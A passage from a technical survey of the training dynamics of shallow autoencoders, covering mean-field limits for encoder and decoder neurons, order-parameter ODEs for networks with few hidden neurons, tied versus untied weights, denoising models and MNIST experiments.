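An autoencoder with a single hidden layer and a linear output cannot do better than PCA, because its reconstructions lie in a flat subspace. A nonlinear decoder can do better because its reconstructions can lie on a curve. For example, if the data are $x=(z,\,z^2-\frac13)$ with $z$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 0.333 and 0.089, so PCA with one direction leaves an error of 0.044. An encoder that outputs $\alpha=z$ and a decoder that traces the parabola leave no error. Networks with the softplus activation, $\sigma(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$,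 can approximate this encoder and decoder as closely as we like if the weights can be large enough.

A tanh network cannot reconstruct the whole parabola accurately. Its neurons have no bias terms, so it computes an odd function, with $\hat x(-x)=-\hat x(x)$. The parabola contains the opposite points $(\pm1/\sqrt3,\,0)$, whose latent numbers $\alpha$ are therefore also opposite. At some point on the parabola between these two, $\alpha$ is zero and the network outputs the origin, which is at least $1/3$ away from every point of the parabola.

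### Two distributions that move each other

The risk is again the reconstruction error, $\mathcal R=\frac12\mathbb E\|x-g(\alpha(x))\|^2$. The curve $g$ is linear in $\rho^{\text{dec}}$, so with the encoder fixed, the risk is a convex quadratic function of the decoder distribution, as it was for a single layer. The latent number is linear in $\rho^{\text{enc}}$, but $g$ is a nonlinear function of that number, so the risk is in general neither quadratic nor convex in $\rho^{\text{enc}}$. For example, if the curve crosses itself, two encoders may reach the crossing point with different latent numbers. An equal mixture of them produces the number halfway between, which lands elsewhere on the curve and can give a larger error than either encoder.

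Each population has its own potential, which measures how the risk changes when we add a little mass at a given neuron:

$$\Psi_{\text{dec}}(u)=\mathbb E\big[\langle\hat x-x,\;u_1\sigma(u_2\alpha(x))\rangle\big],$$

$$\Psi_{\text{enc}}(w)=\mathbb E\big[\langle\hat x-x,\;g'(\alpha(x))\rangle\;w_2\,\sigma(\langle w_1,x\rangle)\big].$$

Das and colleagues use mean-field scaling in both layers and a step size of $\epsilon\,\xi(k\epsilon)$ at step $k$, where the schedule $\xi$ can vary during training. The limit consists of two continuity equations:

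$$\partial_t\rho^{\text{dec}}_t=\xi(t)\,\mathrm{div}_u\big(\rho^{\text{dec}}_t\nabla_u\Psi_{\text{dec}}\big),\qquad \partial_t\rho^{\text{enc}}_t=\xi(t)\,\mathrm{div}_w\big(\rho^{\text{enc}}_t\nabla_w\Psi_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Both potentials depend on both distributions, so neither equation can be solved alone.

The decoder's potential has the same form as with one layer, except that the input is $\alpha(x)$. The encoder's potential has a new factor, $g'(\alpha)=\int u_1u_2\,\sigma'(u_2\alpha)\,\rho^{\text{dec}}(du)$, which is the derivative of the decoder's output with respect to $\alpha$, averaged over all decoder neurons. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing gradients in layered networks, passes the output error backward through each layer's derivatives. Here it reduces the $d$-dimensional error for each input to a single number, $\langle\hat x-x,\,g'(\alpha(x))\rangle$,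 which is the same for every encoder neuron.

The vector $g'(\alpha)$ points along the curve, so the signal moves $\alpha(x)$ in the direction that brings the reconstruction closer to $x$. The signal is zero when the remaining error is perpendicular to the curve. For a fixed encoder, the best decoder sets $g(\alpha)$ to the average of all inputs that share the latent number $\alpha$.

### Following a finite network over time

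For a training time $T$, Das and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-7e^{-\delta^2}$ the risk of the finite network stays within

$$10M^3C\,\max(1,T)\,e^{CT^2}\sqrt{\max\big(\tfrac1N,\epsilon\big)}\Big(\sqrt{d+1+\log\big(N\max(\tfrac T\epsilon,1)\big)}+\delta\Big)$$

of the mean-field risk at every step up to $T$. The constant $M$ bounds the inputs, the contributions of single neurons and all the derivatives that the proof needs. If the step schedule never exceeds $\xi_{\max}$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $C$ is $1000\,M^{10}$ times the larger of the two numbers $L\,\xi_{\max}^2$ and $d^{1/4}\,\xi_{\max}$.

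A similar bound holds for the average of any bounded Lipschitz function over the encoder neurons or the decoder neurons. Since $\alpha(x)$ is such an average, the theorem also implies that the finite network's latent number for a given input approaches its limiting value.

As in the one-layer case, the proof pairs each real neuron with an ideal partner and splits the gap between them into errors from finite steps, displaced neurons, sampling and random inputs. A displaced encoder neuron shifts the latent number that all the decoder neurons receive, and a displaced decoder neuron changes the signal that returns to the encoder. Das and colleagues therefore bound the sum of the two populations' squared gaps. To control the sampling error, they compare distributions only through the functions that appear in the forces, which are the contributions of encoder and decoder neurons and the decoder's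 derivative. A distance that compares distributions through all Lipschitz functions would shrink much more slowly as $N$ grows in high dimension.

Nguyen's proof for the tied network could drop the interaction between neurons because gradient descent on a squared error damps it. That step does not apply in the same form here, because displacing one encoder neuron also changes the slope $g'$ at the shifted latent number, which changes the forces on other neurons. This effect is multiplied by the error $\hat x-x$, so it can amplify displacements as well as damp them. Das and colleagues use plain Lipschitz bounds instead.

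### How much the time bound promises

In the favourable case $M=1$ with a constant schedule $\xi=1$, the constant is $C=1000\,d^{1/4}$, which is at least 1000. To keep $e^{CT^2}/\sqrt N$ below 1, the network needs more than $e^{2CT^2}$ neurons per layer. Even with $C=1000$, this is $5\times10^8$ neurons at $T=0.1$ and about $10^{868}$ at $T=1$. Because of the factor in front of $e^{CT^2}/\sqrt N$, bringing the bound below 0.5 for $d=200$ takes at least $10^{12}$ neurons, however short the training. A network that always outputs zero already has an error of at most 0.5 on inputs of length at most 1.

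Much of this comes from the method of proof. The proof squares the gaps and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the time integral, which adds a factor of $T$ before Grönwall's inequality is applied and so produces the $T^2$ in the exponent. If we instead apply Grönwall's inequality to the unsquared gaps, with the same Lipschitz constants and $M=1$, the growth factor is only $e^{8T}$. At $T=1$ this requires more than $9\times10^6$ neurons, which is still large but no longer absurd. The $d^{1/4}$ in the exponent is also avoidable. It appears only because the theorem uses one constant $C$ as both a prefactor and a rate.

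The proof also contains some small errors. A constant of $10^5$ in the main lemma becomes $10^6$ in its proof, and a term of size $d\log N$ later appears as $d+\log N$. Correcting these errors changes constants and a logarithm but not the form of the bound.

More seriously, $M$ can depend on the dimension $d$. Without a factor like Nguyen's $\kappa$, a randomly oriented $w_1$ needs a length of about $\sqrt d$ to give the activation an input of order one. Since $M$ also bounds the derivative of a neuron's response with respect to the input, it must then be of order $\sqrt d$, which makes the $M^{10}$ in the exponent of order $d^5$.

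### The assumptions

The theorems require inputs of bounded length, a twice continuously differentiable activation such as tanh or softplus, and weights that stay in a compact convex set. Nguyen found an explicit solution for the ReLU and Gaussian data, but the theorems do not cover that setting because the ReLU is not differentiable at zero and Gaussian data are unbounded.

Das and colleagues describe the compact set as the hard-constrained version of the usual penalty on squared weights. But their SGD rule has no penalty and no projection back onto the set, so bounded weights are an additional assumption about the training run. This assumption could be derived for tanh networks with bounded initial weights under exact gradient flow. The risk cannot rise, so the output weights $u_1$ grow at most linearly in time, which limits the growth of the other weights. But the resulting $M$ would increase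 with $T$ and make the exponential worse.

### The best finite and the best infinite network

The comparison of minima has much better constants. The lowest risk that a network with $N$ encoder and $N$ decoder neurons can reach differs from the lowest mean-field risk by at most

$$\frac{3M^4+M^2}{2N}+\frac{M^4}{N^2}.$$

For $M=1$ and $N=100$ this is 0.02. A finite network is a special case of the mean-field network, so its risk cannot be lower than the mean-field minimum. To bound how much higher the minimum risk of a finite network can be, Das and colleagues draw $N$ neurons for each layer at random from a nearly optimal pair of distributions. The sampled latent number has the right mean and a variance of at most $M^2/N$. In a second-order Taylor expansion of the risk around the correct latent number, the first-order term averages to zero and the second-order term adds at most $3M^4/(2N)$.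 Sampling the decoder adds the remaining terms. Since the average risk over all such draws satisfies the bound, at least one draw does too.

Like the $1/N$ result for a single layer by Mei and colleagues, this leaves open whether training finds such a network.

### A condition that is necessary but not sufficient

The third theorem states that at a global minimum all decoder neurons lie where $\Psi_{\text{dec}}$ takes its lowest value, and all encoder neurons where $\Psi_{\text{enc}}$ does. Suppose some decoder neurons sit where the potential exceeds its minimum by at least $\Delta$. Moving a small mass $s$ of them to the minimum changes the risk by at most $-s\Delta$ plus a multiple of $s^2$, which is negative for small $s$, so the original distribution was not optimal. For the encoder, the moved mass shifts the latent number, and a Taylor expansion of the decoder gives a change of at most

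$$-s\Delta+6M^4s^2+4M^5s^3+2M^6s^4,$$

which is also negative when $s$ is small.

In the single-layer case the corresponding condition is also sufficient, because the risk is convex in the one distribution. With two populations, the conditions are not sufficient. If the activation is tanh and every weight is zero, both potentials are zero everywhere, so every neuron sits at a minimum, yet the network outputs zero for every input. Changing only the encoder has no effect because the decoder outputs zero for any input, and changing only the decoder has no effect because its input is always zero. The risk falls only if both change together, but the conditions apply to each population separately. For a fixed encoder, however, the decoder's condition guarantees the best decoder.

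### A start from which the limit never moves

The same problem affects an ordinary random start, a consequence that Das and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that the data are symmetric about zero, and that the initial distributions do not change when $w_1$ or $u_1$ changes sign, as with centred Gaussian or uniform weights (truncated to keep them bounded). The encoder's symmetry makes $\alpha(-x)=\alpha(x)$, and the decoder's symmetry makes $g(\alpha)=0$ for every $\alpha$. Both the output and $g'$ are then zero, so the encoder neurons receive no force. The decoder neurons receive none either, because $\Psi_{\text{dec}}(u)=-\mathbb E[\langle x,u_1\rangle\sigma(u_2\alpha(x))]$ averages an odd function of $x$ over symmetric data. Since both potentials are flat, the start satisfies the condition for a global minimum, and the mean-field network outputs zero throughout training.

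A finite network does escape, as a one-dimensional linear example shows. Let the data have variance 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be the averages of $w_1w_2$ and $u_1u_2$. The output is $pq\,x$, and under exact gradient flow with $\xi=1$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=q(1-pq)\,\overline{w_1^2+w_2^2},\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=p(1-pq)\,\overline{u_1^2+u_2^2},$$

where the bars denote averages over neurons. With independent weights of mean zero and variance 1, both barred averages start near 2, and $p$ and $q$ start at about $\pm1/\sqrt N$. They then grow roughly like $e^{2t}$ and reach order one at $t\approx\frac14\ln N$, which is 2.3 for $N=10{,}000$. In the infinite-width limit $p=q=0$ at all times. The tracking theorem remains true, since it fixes $T$ before $N$ grows, but for such a start it covers only the period before learning begins.

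The tied network did not have this problem, because each tied neuron contributes an output with a positive component along the input. Getting an informative limit here requires breaking the symmetry at the start, for example by correlating $w_1$ with $w_2$ in the encoder. The theorem allows this because it doesn't require the initial distributions to be symmetric.

The latent number vanishes because of the $1/N$ scaling. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) studies Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution rather than values from a single training run. It proves that when the other layers become infinitely wide and the bottleneck stays finite, the network becomes a composition of Gaussian processes, which are random functions with jointly Gaussian values. The bottleneck's activity then remains random, whereas under the $1/N$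 scaling it becomes deterministic and the symmetry can cancel it exactly.

*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020) proves a stronger result for ordinary multilayer networks. If the first-layer weights initially cover the whole weight space, they continue to do so during training, and the paper uses this to show that the limit is a global minimum if training converges. Das and colleagues have no such theorem for the bottleneck, and weights confined to a compact set cannot cover the whole space.

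### What the latent variable encodes

Das and colleagues ask what structure a nonlinear autoencoder's representation has, and write that their framework lets them analyze it directly. The equations define $\alpha(x)$ at every moment, but the paper does not solve them for any data distribution. It contains no simulations, and its one figure comparing learned codes illustrates the motivation. The symmetries that made the overcomplete networks solvable help little here, because applying them to both layers forces the output to be zero.

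The risk determines at most the decoder's curve and which inputs map to the same point on it, so even complete knowledge of the minimum would not determine the code. If $h$ is any invertible function of the latent number, an encoder that outputs $h(\alpha(x))$ and a decoder that traces $g(h^{-1}(\cdot))$ give the same reconstructions as $\alpha$ and $g$. This generalises the invertible matrix that can pass between the two factors of a linear autoencoder. The limits on the weights and the activation rule out some choices of $h$, but only the initialisation and the path of training determine which of the remaining choices the network learns.

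The main text treats a single latent number. An appendix outlines the extension to $b$ latent numbers, where a matrix of derivatives replaces $g'$ and the encoder receives $b$ error signals per input. Das and colleagues expect the same rates in $N$ for fixed $b$, with constants that depend on $b$, but do not prove this. If $b$ grows with $d$, how the constants depend on $b$ would need separate analysis. *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* studies shallow networks whose code size grows in proportion to the input dimension. It characterises the minimisers, proves that gradient methods reach them, and describes the features they contain.

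## Few hidden neurons and many inputs: a different limit that also gives ODEs

A network can also compress its input by having few hidden neurons. If the number of neurons $K$ stays fixed while the data dimension $d$ grows, training again follows deterministic equations, but for a different reason than in the wide limit.

| | Wide limit | Few neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | $N$ | $d$ |
| What the equations track | A distribution over weight vectors | Overlaps between $K$ encoder and $K$ decoder vectors |
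| Why the randomness disappears | The output averages over $N$ neurons | An overlap changes by about $1/d$ per step, so the noise averages out over $d$ steps |

Saad and Solla introduced the second approach in 1995 for supervised learning. In their setting, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, and the inputs are uncorrelated. The student's error depends on its weights only through the inner products of its weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. These inner products are the order parameters, and for large $d$ they obey a finite set of ODEs.

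Later work connects the two limits. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* starts from the same overlaps and shows that their deterministic description remains valid outside the limit $d\to\infty$. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) extends Saad and Solla's equations to networks whose width also grows. This extension requires tracking infinitely many order parameters that all influence one another, and the paper assumes without proof that they become deterministic.

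### Data with a few dominant directions

Maria Refinetti and Sebastian Goldt carried the approach over to autoencoders in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*. Their network has separate encoder and decoder vectors:

$$\hat x=\sum_{k=1}^K v_k\,\sigma(\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{\langle w_k,x\rangle}{\sqrt d}.$$

An autoencoder has no suitable teacher, because no network of this kind with $K<d$ computes the identity. Refinetti and Goldt therefore start from the structure of the data. In terms of orthonormal principal directions $u_i$, their inputs have the form

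$$x=\sqrt d\,\sum_{i=1}^M z_iu_i+\xi ,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent Gaussians with variance $s_i^2$ and $\xi$ is noise of order one in each coordinate. The covariance thus has $M$ eigenvalues of order $d$, called spikes, and a bulk of eigenvalues of order one. The spikes have to be this large. If all eigenvalues were of order one, $K$ neurons could capture only a fraction of about $K/d$ of the variance, and the error would hardly change during training.

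The step sizes are $\eta/d$ for the decoder and $\eta/d^2$ for the encoder. Along a principal direction, a decoder vector must have a length of order $\sqrt d$ to reproduce the input, while an encoder vector needs only a length of order one and has the larger gradient. With these step sizes, each vector changes by an amount comparable to its required length over $d$ steps. Training time below is the number of steps multiplied by the decoder's step size.

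### How the equations close

Define $\nu_k=\langle v_k,x\rangle/d$. The order parameters are

$$Q_{kl}=\mathbb E[\lambda_k\lambda_l],\qquad R_{kl}=\mathbb E[\nu_k\lambda_l],\qquad T_{kl}=\mathbb E[\nu_k\nu_l],$$

together with the decoder overlaps $T^0_{kl}=\langle v_k,v_l\rangle/d$. For Gaussian inputs, the $\lambda_k$ and $\nu_k$ are jointly Gaussian, so these numbers determine the average squared error per coordinate:

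$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\hat x-x\|^2=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2-2\sum_k\mathbb E[\nu_k\sigma(\lambda_k)]+\sum_{k,l}T^0_{kl}\,\mathbb E[\sigma(\lambda_k)\sigma(\lambda_l)].$$

However, they do not determine their own evolution. $T$ is a sum over principal directions, with each term multiplied by that direction's eigenvalue. Its rate of change contains a similar sum with the eigenvalue squared, whose rate of change contains one with the eigenvalue cubed, and so on. Refinetti and Goldt avoid this hierarchy by following each eigenvalue's contribution to $Q$, $R$ and $T$ separately. For spiked data, they follow $M$ contributions from the spikes and one from the bulk.

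The remaining averages contain an input component $x_i=\langle u_i,x\rangle$ multiplied by a nonlinear function of the $\lambda_k$. Since all of these variables are Gaussian, the expected value of $x_i$ given $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $\lambda_k$, and

$$\mathbb E[x_i\,\sigma(\lambda_k)]=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda_k\sigma(\lambda_k)]}{Q_{kk}}\;\mathbb E[x_i\lambda_k].$$

The first factor depends only on $Q$. The second is the eigenvalue times the component of $w_k$ along $u_i$, up to a power of $d$. The other averages reduce in the same way, so the equations form a closed system.

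The full equations take up several lines each, but they have a simple interpretation. Let $a_{ki}=\langle w_k,u_i\rangle$ and $b_{ki}=\langle v_k,u_i\rangle/\sqrt d$. Up to a term from the decoder's initial random component in the bulk, which dies out, the equations are gradient descent on

$$\frac12\,\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^M\Big(z_i-\sum_{k=1}^K b_{ki}\,\sigma(\lambda_k)\Big)^2,\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_{i=1}^M a_{ki}z_i+\text{noise}.$$

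Training on $d$ inputs thus reduces to training a small autoencoder on the $M$ numbers $z_i$. Terms quadratic in the weight updates vanish as $d$ grows, so $\eta$ affects only the speed of training. The noise in $\lambda_k$ comes from the encoder's random initial weights in the bulk directions. In the limit, these weights do not change unless the training rule includes weight decay, which removes them.

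### One principal component after another

Refinetti and Goldt compared the equations with SGD for $K=3$ neurons, $M=3$ spikes and $d=1000$, using the sigmoidal activation $\sigma(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$. The predicted error curve matches the simulation. The error drops in steps, and between drops it plateaus first at the PCA error for one component, then at the PCA error for two.

In the small autoencoder, $a_{ki}$ and $b_{ki}$ reinforce each other while the weights are small, and both grow roughly like $e^{0.8\,s_i^2t}$, so directions with larger variance emerge first. The plateaus correspond to the saddle points that Baldi and Hornik found for linear networks. In the wide ReLU network, the directions also appeared in order of variance, but each one evolved independently. In the small autoencoder, they share a few neurons, which on a plateau generally represent a rotated combination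 of the components learned so far.

### Alignment, then rescaling

With one neuron and one spike ($K=M=1$, $d=500$), learning has two phases. Until about $t=10$, the error falls exponentially while the weight vectors turn toward the principal direction. After that, the error falls as a power of time, and only the encoder length $a$ and the decoder length $b\sqrt d$ still change. $a$ shrinks like $t^{-\delta}$ and $b\sqrt d$ grows like $t^{\delta}$, with a measured $\delta\approx1/6$.

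Shrinking the encoder keeps $\lambda$ in the range where the activation is nearly linear, and the longer decoder restores the size of the output. To see how much this helps, suppose that the bulk noise is negligible and the decoder has its best length for a given $a$. The fraction of the direction's variance that remains unreconstructed is then

$$1-\frac{y}{\arcsin y},\qquad y=\frac{a^2s^2}{1+a^2s^2}.$$

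This is 4.5% at $as=1$ and about $(as)^4/6$ when $as$ is small, so the network approaches the PCA error only as the encoder shrinks to zero. (The appendix by Refinetti and Goldt omits the arcsine and wrongly concludes that a suitable decoder reaches the PCA error at any encoder length.)

The exponent follows from the same formula. For small $a$, the best decoder has $b\approx\sqrt{\pi/2}/a$, which turns the loss into $\pi^2s^6/(48b^4)$. At this stage $b$ is much larger than $a$ and accounts for nearly all of the movement, so gradient descent gives

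$$\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{\pi^2s^6}{12\,b^5},\qquad b^6\approx\frac{\pi^2s^6}{2}\,t .$$

So $\delta$ is exactly $1/6$ at late times, and the unreconstructed fraction falls as $0.14\,t^{-2/3}$. By $t=1000$ it is still 0.14%.

In a linear network, all pairs with $ab=1$ have the same error, and gradient flow leaves $b^2-a^2$ unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) showed in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* that SGD with finite steps can still make the decoder grow. Once the network projects onto the principal subspace, the remaining error is perpendicular to that subspace. The encoder's gradient is then zero for every input, but the decoder's gradient still fluctuates from one input to the next. The decoder's random steps are perpendicular to its existing vectors, so they make those vectors longer.

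For batches of $B$ examples and steps of size $\epsilon$, this drift takes about $B/\epsilon^2$ steps, whereas returning to the principal subspace after a disturbance takes about $1/\epsilon$. The drift stops when the step size times the largest curvature of the loss reaches about 2, beyond which training would become unstable. It is a second-order effect of the step size and disappears in Refinetti and Goldt's limit, so it cannot explain the power law in the sigmoidal network. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also report preliminary evidence of a similar drift in ReLU networks.

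### Why tied sigmoidal neurons fail here

A tied network cannot shrink its encoder while lengthening its decoder. In simulations with $K=5$ and $d=1000$, the tied sigmoidal network did hardly better than chance, while the untied one reached the PCA error. By contrast, Nguyen's tied tanh network copied its training data almost perfectly.

The size of the inputs matters here. Take a single tied neuron $\hat x=w\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$ that reconstructs one direction, along which the input has standard deviation $s$. To reproduce small inputs, the neuron needs $\|w\|^2\approx\sqrt{\pi/2}$, and if $s$ is also small, it stays in the linear range. Optimising $\|w\|$ leaves these fractions of the variance unreconstructed:

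| Standard deviation of the input | Unreconstructed variance |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 8% |
| very large | 36% |

In Refinetti and Goldt's scaling, the input along a spike is of order $\sqrt d$. A tied weight vector must be equally long to produce such an output, which saturates the activation completely, so the neuron outputs one of two values depending on the sign of $z_i$ (the last row of the table). Five such neurons, each assigned to its own principal direction, would still capture 64% of the variance along those directions. Saturation alone therefore does not explain a result close to chance, and training must also have missed this solution.

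Other work with smaller inputs agrees with the table. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders*, Cui and Zdeborová (2023) found that a tied bottleneck network trained alone essentially learns PCA on Gaussian mixtures whose cluster centres have a length of order one. For data with an additional hidden direction, *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* predicts that a single tied tanh neuron also finds the leading principal direction, though its reconstruction error stays above that of PCA.

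Nguyen's wide tanh network is nearly linear on inputs of similar norm without relying on the linear range of tanh, because it averages over many partly saturated neurons with different directions. A few neurons cannot average in this way, because each contributes a fixed vector times a nonlinear function of one projection. A wide tied tanh network would also distort spiked data, because the norm there varies widely between inputs.

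### Two ReLU neurons for one linear direction

The ReLU handles large inputs well, because doubling the input doubles the output, but each neuron outputs zero on half of the inputs. In the wide network, neurons with opposite weight vectors compensate for this, since $w\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)-w\,\sigma(-\langle w,x\rangle)=w\,\langle w,x\rangle$. A small network needs two neurons for each direction it reproduces linearly. This is also true with untied weights. The even part of the output is $\frac12\sum_kv_k|\langle w_k,x\rangle|$, which must vanish if the output is linear, and the functions $|\langle w_k,x\rangle|$ are linearly independent unless some of the $w_k$ are parallel. An exactly linear output therefore requires at least two neurons with parallel encoder vectors for each direction.

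Refinetti and Goldt found that ReLU networks without trained biases generally reach only about the PCA error for $K/2$ components. They suggest that this is because only half of the neurons have a positive input and can use the linear part of the activation. This explanation is incomplete, because half of the neurons in the wide network also output zero on any given input, yet that network still copies its input exactly. The small network has too few neurons to cancel the even part of the ReLU.

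$K/2$ is not a strict limit on the error, though, because neurons that cancel only approximately can do better than exact pairs. For example, if two directions have equal variance, three tied neurons spaced 120° apart in their plane capture 84% of the variance with the best weight length. A pair for one direction and a single neuron for the other would capture 75%.

Trained biases offer another way out. In the simulations with $K=5$ and $d=1000$, only the untied network with trained biases came close to the PCA error. Its biases $\beta_k$ became large and positive, which keeps the neurons active on almost all inputs. The output is then approximately

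$$\hat x\approx\sum_kv_k\lambda_k+\sum_kv_k\beta_k .$$

The first sum can equal the PCA reconstruction. The second is a constant vector that adds to the error because the decoder has no bias to cancel it. This vector can vanish only if the decoder vectors are linearly dependent, in which case they span one fewer direction. Five neurons can therefore reproduce four directions as accurately as desired, but not five. An output bias would remove this restriction.

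### Recovering the individual components

To make each neuron learn a single principal component instead of a mixture, Refinetti and Goldt adapted an older learning rule by Sanger. When they update neuron $k$, they compute the error using only the first $k$ neurons:

$$x-\sum_{l=1}^{k}v_l\,\sigma(\lambda_l).$$

The first neuron has to reconstruct the input alone, so it learns the leading component. Each later neuron learns what the earlier ones leave over. In a test with $K=4$ and sinusoidal principal directions, the first neuron's weights converged to the leading sinusoid, whereas ordinary SGD produced a mixture. Both methods reached the PCA error. The truncated updates can raise the error temporarily because they do not follow the gradient of the total loss.

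The ordered code is useful when only part of it is available. With $K=64$ neurons trained on small images of clothing, the first five neurons of the truncated network gave a recognisable reconstruction of a sweatshirt, while those of the ordinary network mixed the sweatshirt with traces of trousers.

### What has a proof

Refinetti and Goldt describe their equations as asymptotically exact, but derive them heuristically and leave exactness as a conjecture. For supervised two-layer networks, later papers proved that SGD converges to Saad and Solla's equations. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) gives general theorems for finite sets of summary statistics, and *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) handles data with a general covariance by following each eigenvalue separately. A proof for autoencoders would have to control the same dependence on the eigenvalues, but the 2023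 paper deals with supervised models, and the conjecture appears to remain open for nonlinear autoencoders.

*Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) proves the ODE limit for a related linear model, a variational autoencoder. This model encodes each input as a probability distribution, and its objective includes a penalty with weight $\beta$ that keeps this distribution close to a fixed one. At $\beta=0$ the objective becomes that of an ordinary autoencoder. The paper shows that up to any time $T$ the model's order parameters stay, on average, within $C(T)/\sqrt d$ of the solution of the ODEs. The constant $C(T)$ does not depend on $d$ but may grow with $T$, so the theorem, like the basic mean-field bounds, covers only fixed training times.

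Golikov and colleagues proved a limit for tied linear networks in which the width $N$ grows but $N/d$ goes to zero. The neurons then remain nearly orthogonal, and all of them have almost the same squared length $a$. Let $m(q)$ be the average eigenvalue of the sample covariance when an eigenvalue $\mu$ has weight $e^{q\mu}$. Two equations describe training:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=4a\,m(q)\,(1-a),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2(2-a),\qquad q(0)=0 .$$

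As $q$ increases, the weights concentrate on directions with large eigenvalues. From a start with $a(0)\le2$, the length approaches 1 and the neurons turn toward the strongest directions. If $a(0)>2$, $q$ decreases at first and the neurons turn toward the weakest directions. They may never return. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the eigenvalues is zero, as happens when there are fewer training inputs than coordinates. The neurons then stay trapped in directions without data if

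$$\frac{a(0)^2f^2}{a(0)-1}>4 ,$$

which for $f=1/2$ means $a(0)>14.9$.

This trap is a consequence of tying the weights. Consider one neuron $w$ perpendicular to all the data, and turn it slightly so that $\langle w,x\rangle=\delta$ for an input $x$ of length one. The squared error becomes

$$\|x-\delta w\|^2=1-2\delta^2+\delta^2\|w\|^2 ,$$

which is larger than before if $\|w\|^2>2$. A long tied neuron therefore cannot start to encode anything without adding a large wrong output. Untied linear networks have no such local minima, and in the wide tied network large initial weights did no lasting harm, since all gains fell toward 1.

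### Denoising autoencoders

The order-parameter approach also covers networks that remove noise, which generative diffusion models use to turn random noise into samples. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, add a skip connection to a tied network with $K$ neurons, so that the output is

$$\hat x=b\,x+\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^Kw_k\,\sigma\Big(\frac{\langle w_k,x\rangle}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

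where $b$ is now a single trainable number and $x$ is a noisy input. (The full model can also give the neurons information about the noise level.) The data come from a Gaussian mixture whose centres span a low-dimensional space. The order parameters measure the overlaps of the weights with each other, with the centres and with the covariances. With two tanh neurons, three clusters and $d=1000$, the solution of the ODEs agrees well with SGD. The derivation follows Saad and Solla and is again heuristic.

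Tying the weights does no harm in this model, because the skip connection supplies the linear part of the map. Cui and Zdeborová consider tied weights an advantage because they keep the neurons out of the linear range. A single hidden layer can do no better than a linear map when it has to reconstruct its input, but removing noise from clustered data requires a nonlinear map. Their full network, with the skip connection, had a much lower error than PCA.

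The equation for $b$ can be solved explicitly. If the noisy input is the average of a clean input and Gaussian noise of variance 1, $b$ converges exponentially to $2\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the average eigenvalue of the clusters' covariances. When a few eigenvalues are large and most are tiny, $\Lambda$ and therefore $b$ are small, and the generated samples vary too little. Cui and colleagues relate this to mode collapse, the loss of diversity in generative models. Training a second model on the first model's samples made the collapse worse.

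### Dynamical mean-field theory

Despite its name, dynamical mean-field theory describes a third limit, in which the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights and training reuses the same examples. The weights then become correlated with those examples, so each update depends on the whole history of training. The theory therefore has equations for functions of two times, such as the correlation between the weights at step $l$ and at an earlier step $l'$, instead of a few ODEs for the present state. *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) proves these equations for a family of full-batch training methods on Gaussian mixtures, by comparing training with a simpler random process that has the same distribution up to small perturbations. The analyses by Nguyen and by Refinetti and Goldt avoid this dependence on history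 by drawing a fresh input at every step.

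## Real data and structure beyond the covariance

Most of the results so far assume Gaussian data, which the covariance describes completely when the mean is zero. Images are not Gaussian, but Nguyen conjectured that the limiting dynamics of the tied autoencoder are the same for a broad class of distributions with mean zero and the same covariance. Such insensitivity to the details of a distribution is called universality. As partial support, Nguyen cites a 2004 observation by Andrew Ng that many learning methods, including networks started from independent Gaussian weights, are insensitive to rotations of the input. But rotating images does not make them Gaussian, so the main support comes from experiments.

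### Handwritten digits

Nguyen trained ReLU networks with $N=20{,}000$ neurons on MNIST ($28\times28$ pixels, so $d=784$). The preprocessing subtracts the mean image, rotates the coordinates to the principal directions and divides by $\sqrt d$. None of these steps makes the images more Gaussian. The rotation has no effect on training. The division makes each $\Sigma_i^2$ equal to an eigenvalue of the original pixel covariance, which determines how strong a given penalty $\lambda$ is. The predictions use the ReLU formulas with the eigenvalues of the training images.

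The setting departs from the theorem in several ways besides the shape of the distribution. The covariance eigenvalues of MNIST fall off quickly, whereas the theorem requires the smallest one not to be too small. Training also reuses the 60,000 images. With batches of 100, the longer of the two runs goes through them more than 1,600 times. This reuse probably does little harm, because there are 77 times as many images as coordinates, so the sample covariance is accurate along the directions that matter.

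In the first experiment, $\lambda=0.2$ and $r_0=2.5$. The measured error on 10,000 test images follows the predicted curve reasonably well. Nguyen also plotted the average squared weight along the ten strongest directions and along the other 774. The first average settles at a positive value and the second goes to nearly zero. The split at ten is only for plotting. The formula predicts that every direction with $\Sigma_i^2>2\lambda=0.4$ survives, and a few survivors in the second group would barely show in the plot. If 20 of the 774 directions ended with $r_i^2=0.5$, the average would still be only 0.013.

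The trained network's reproductions of digits are recognisable but blurry, as the predicted shrinkage implies. Nguyen also gave the network six images that are not digits: two handwritten letters, two images of clothing and two computer-generated patterns. The outputs are hardly recognisable and contain features of digits, because the network keeps only the directions in which digits vary strongly.

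At the end of training, a random sample of $M=400$ neurons from this network has almost the same error as the full network, even though the images have 784 pixels. This agrees with the sampling-error formula, in which directions that have disappeared from the weights no longer add noise.

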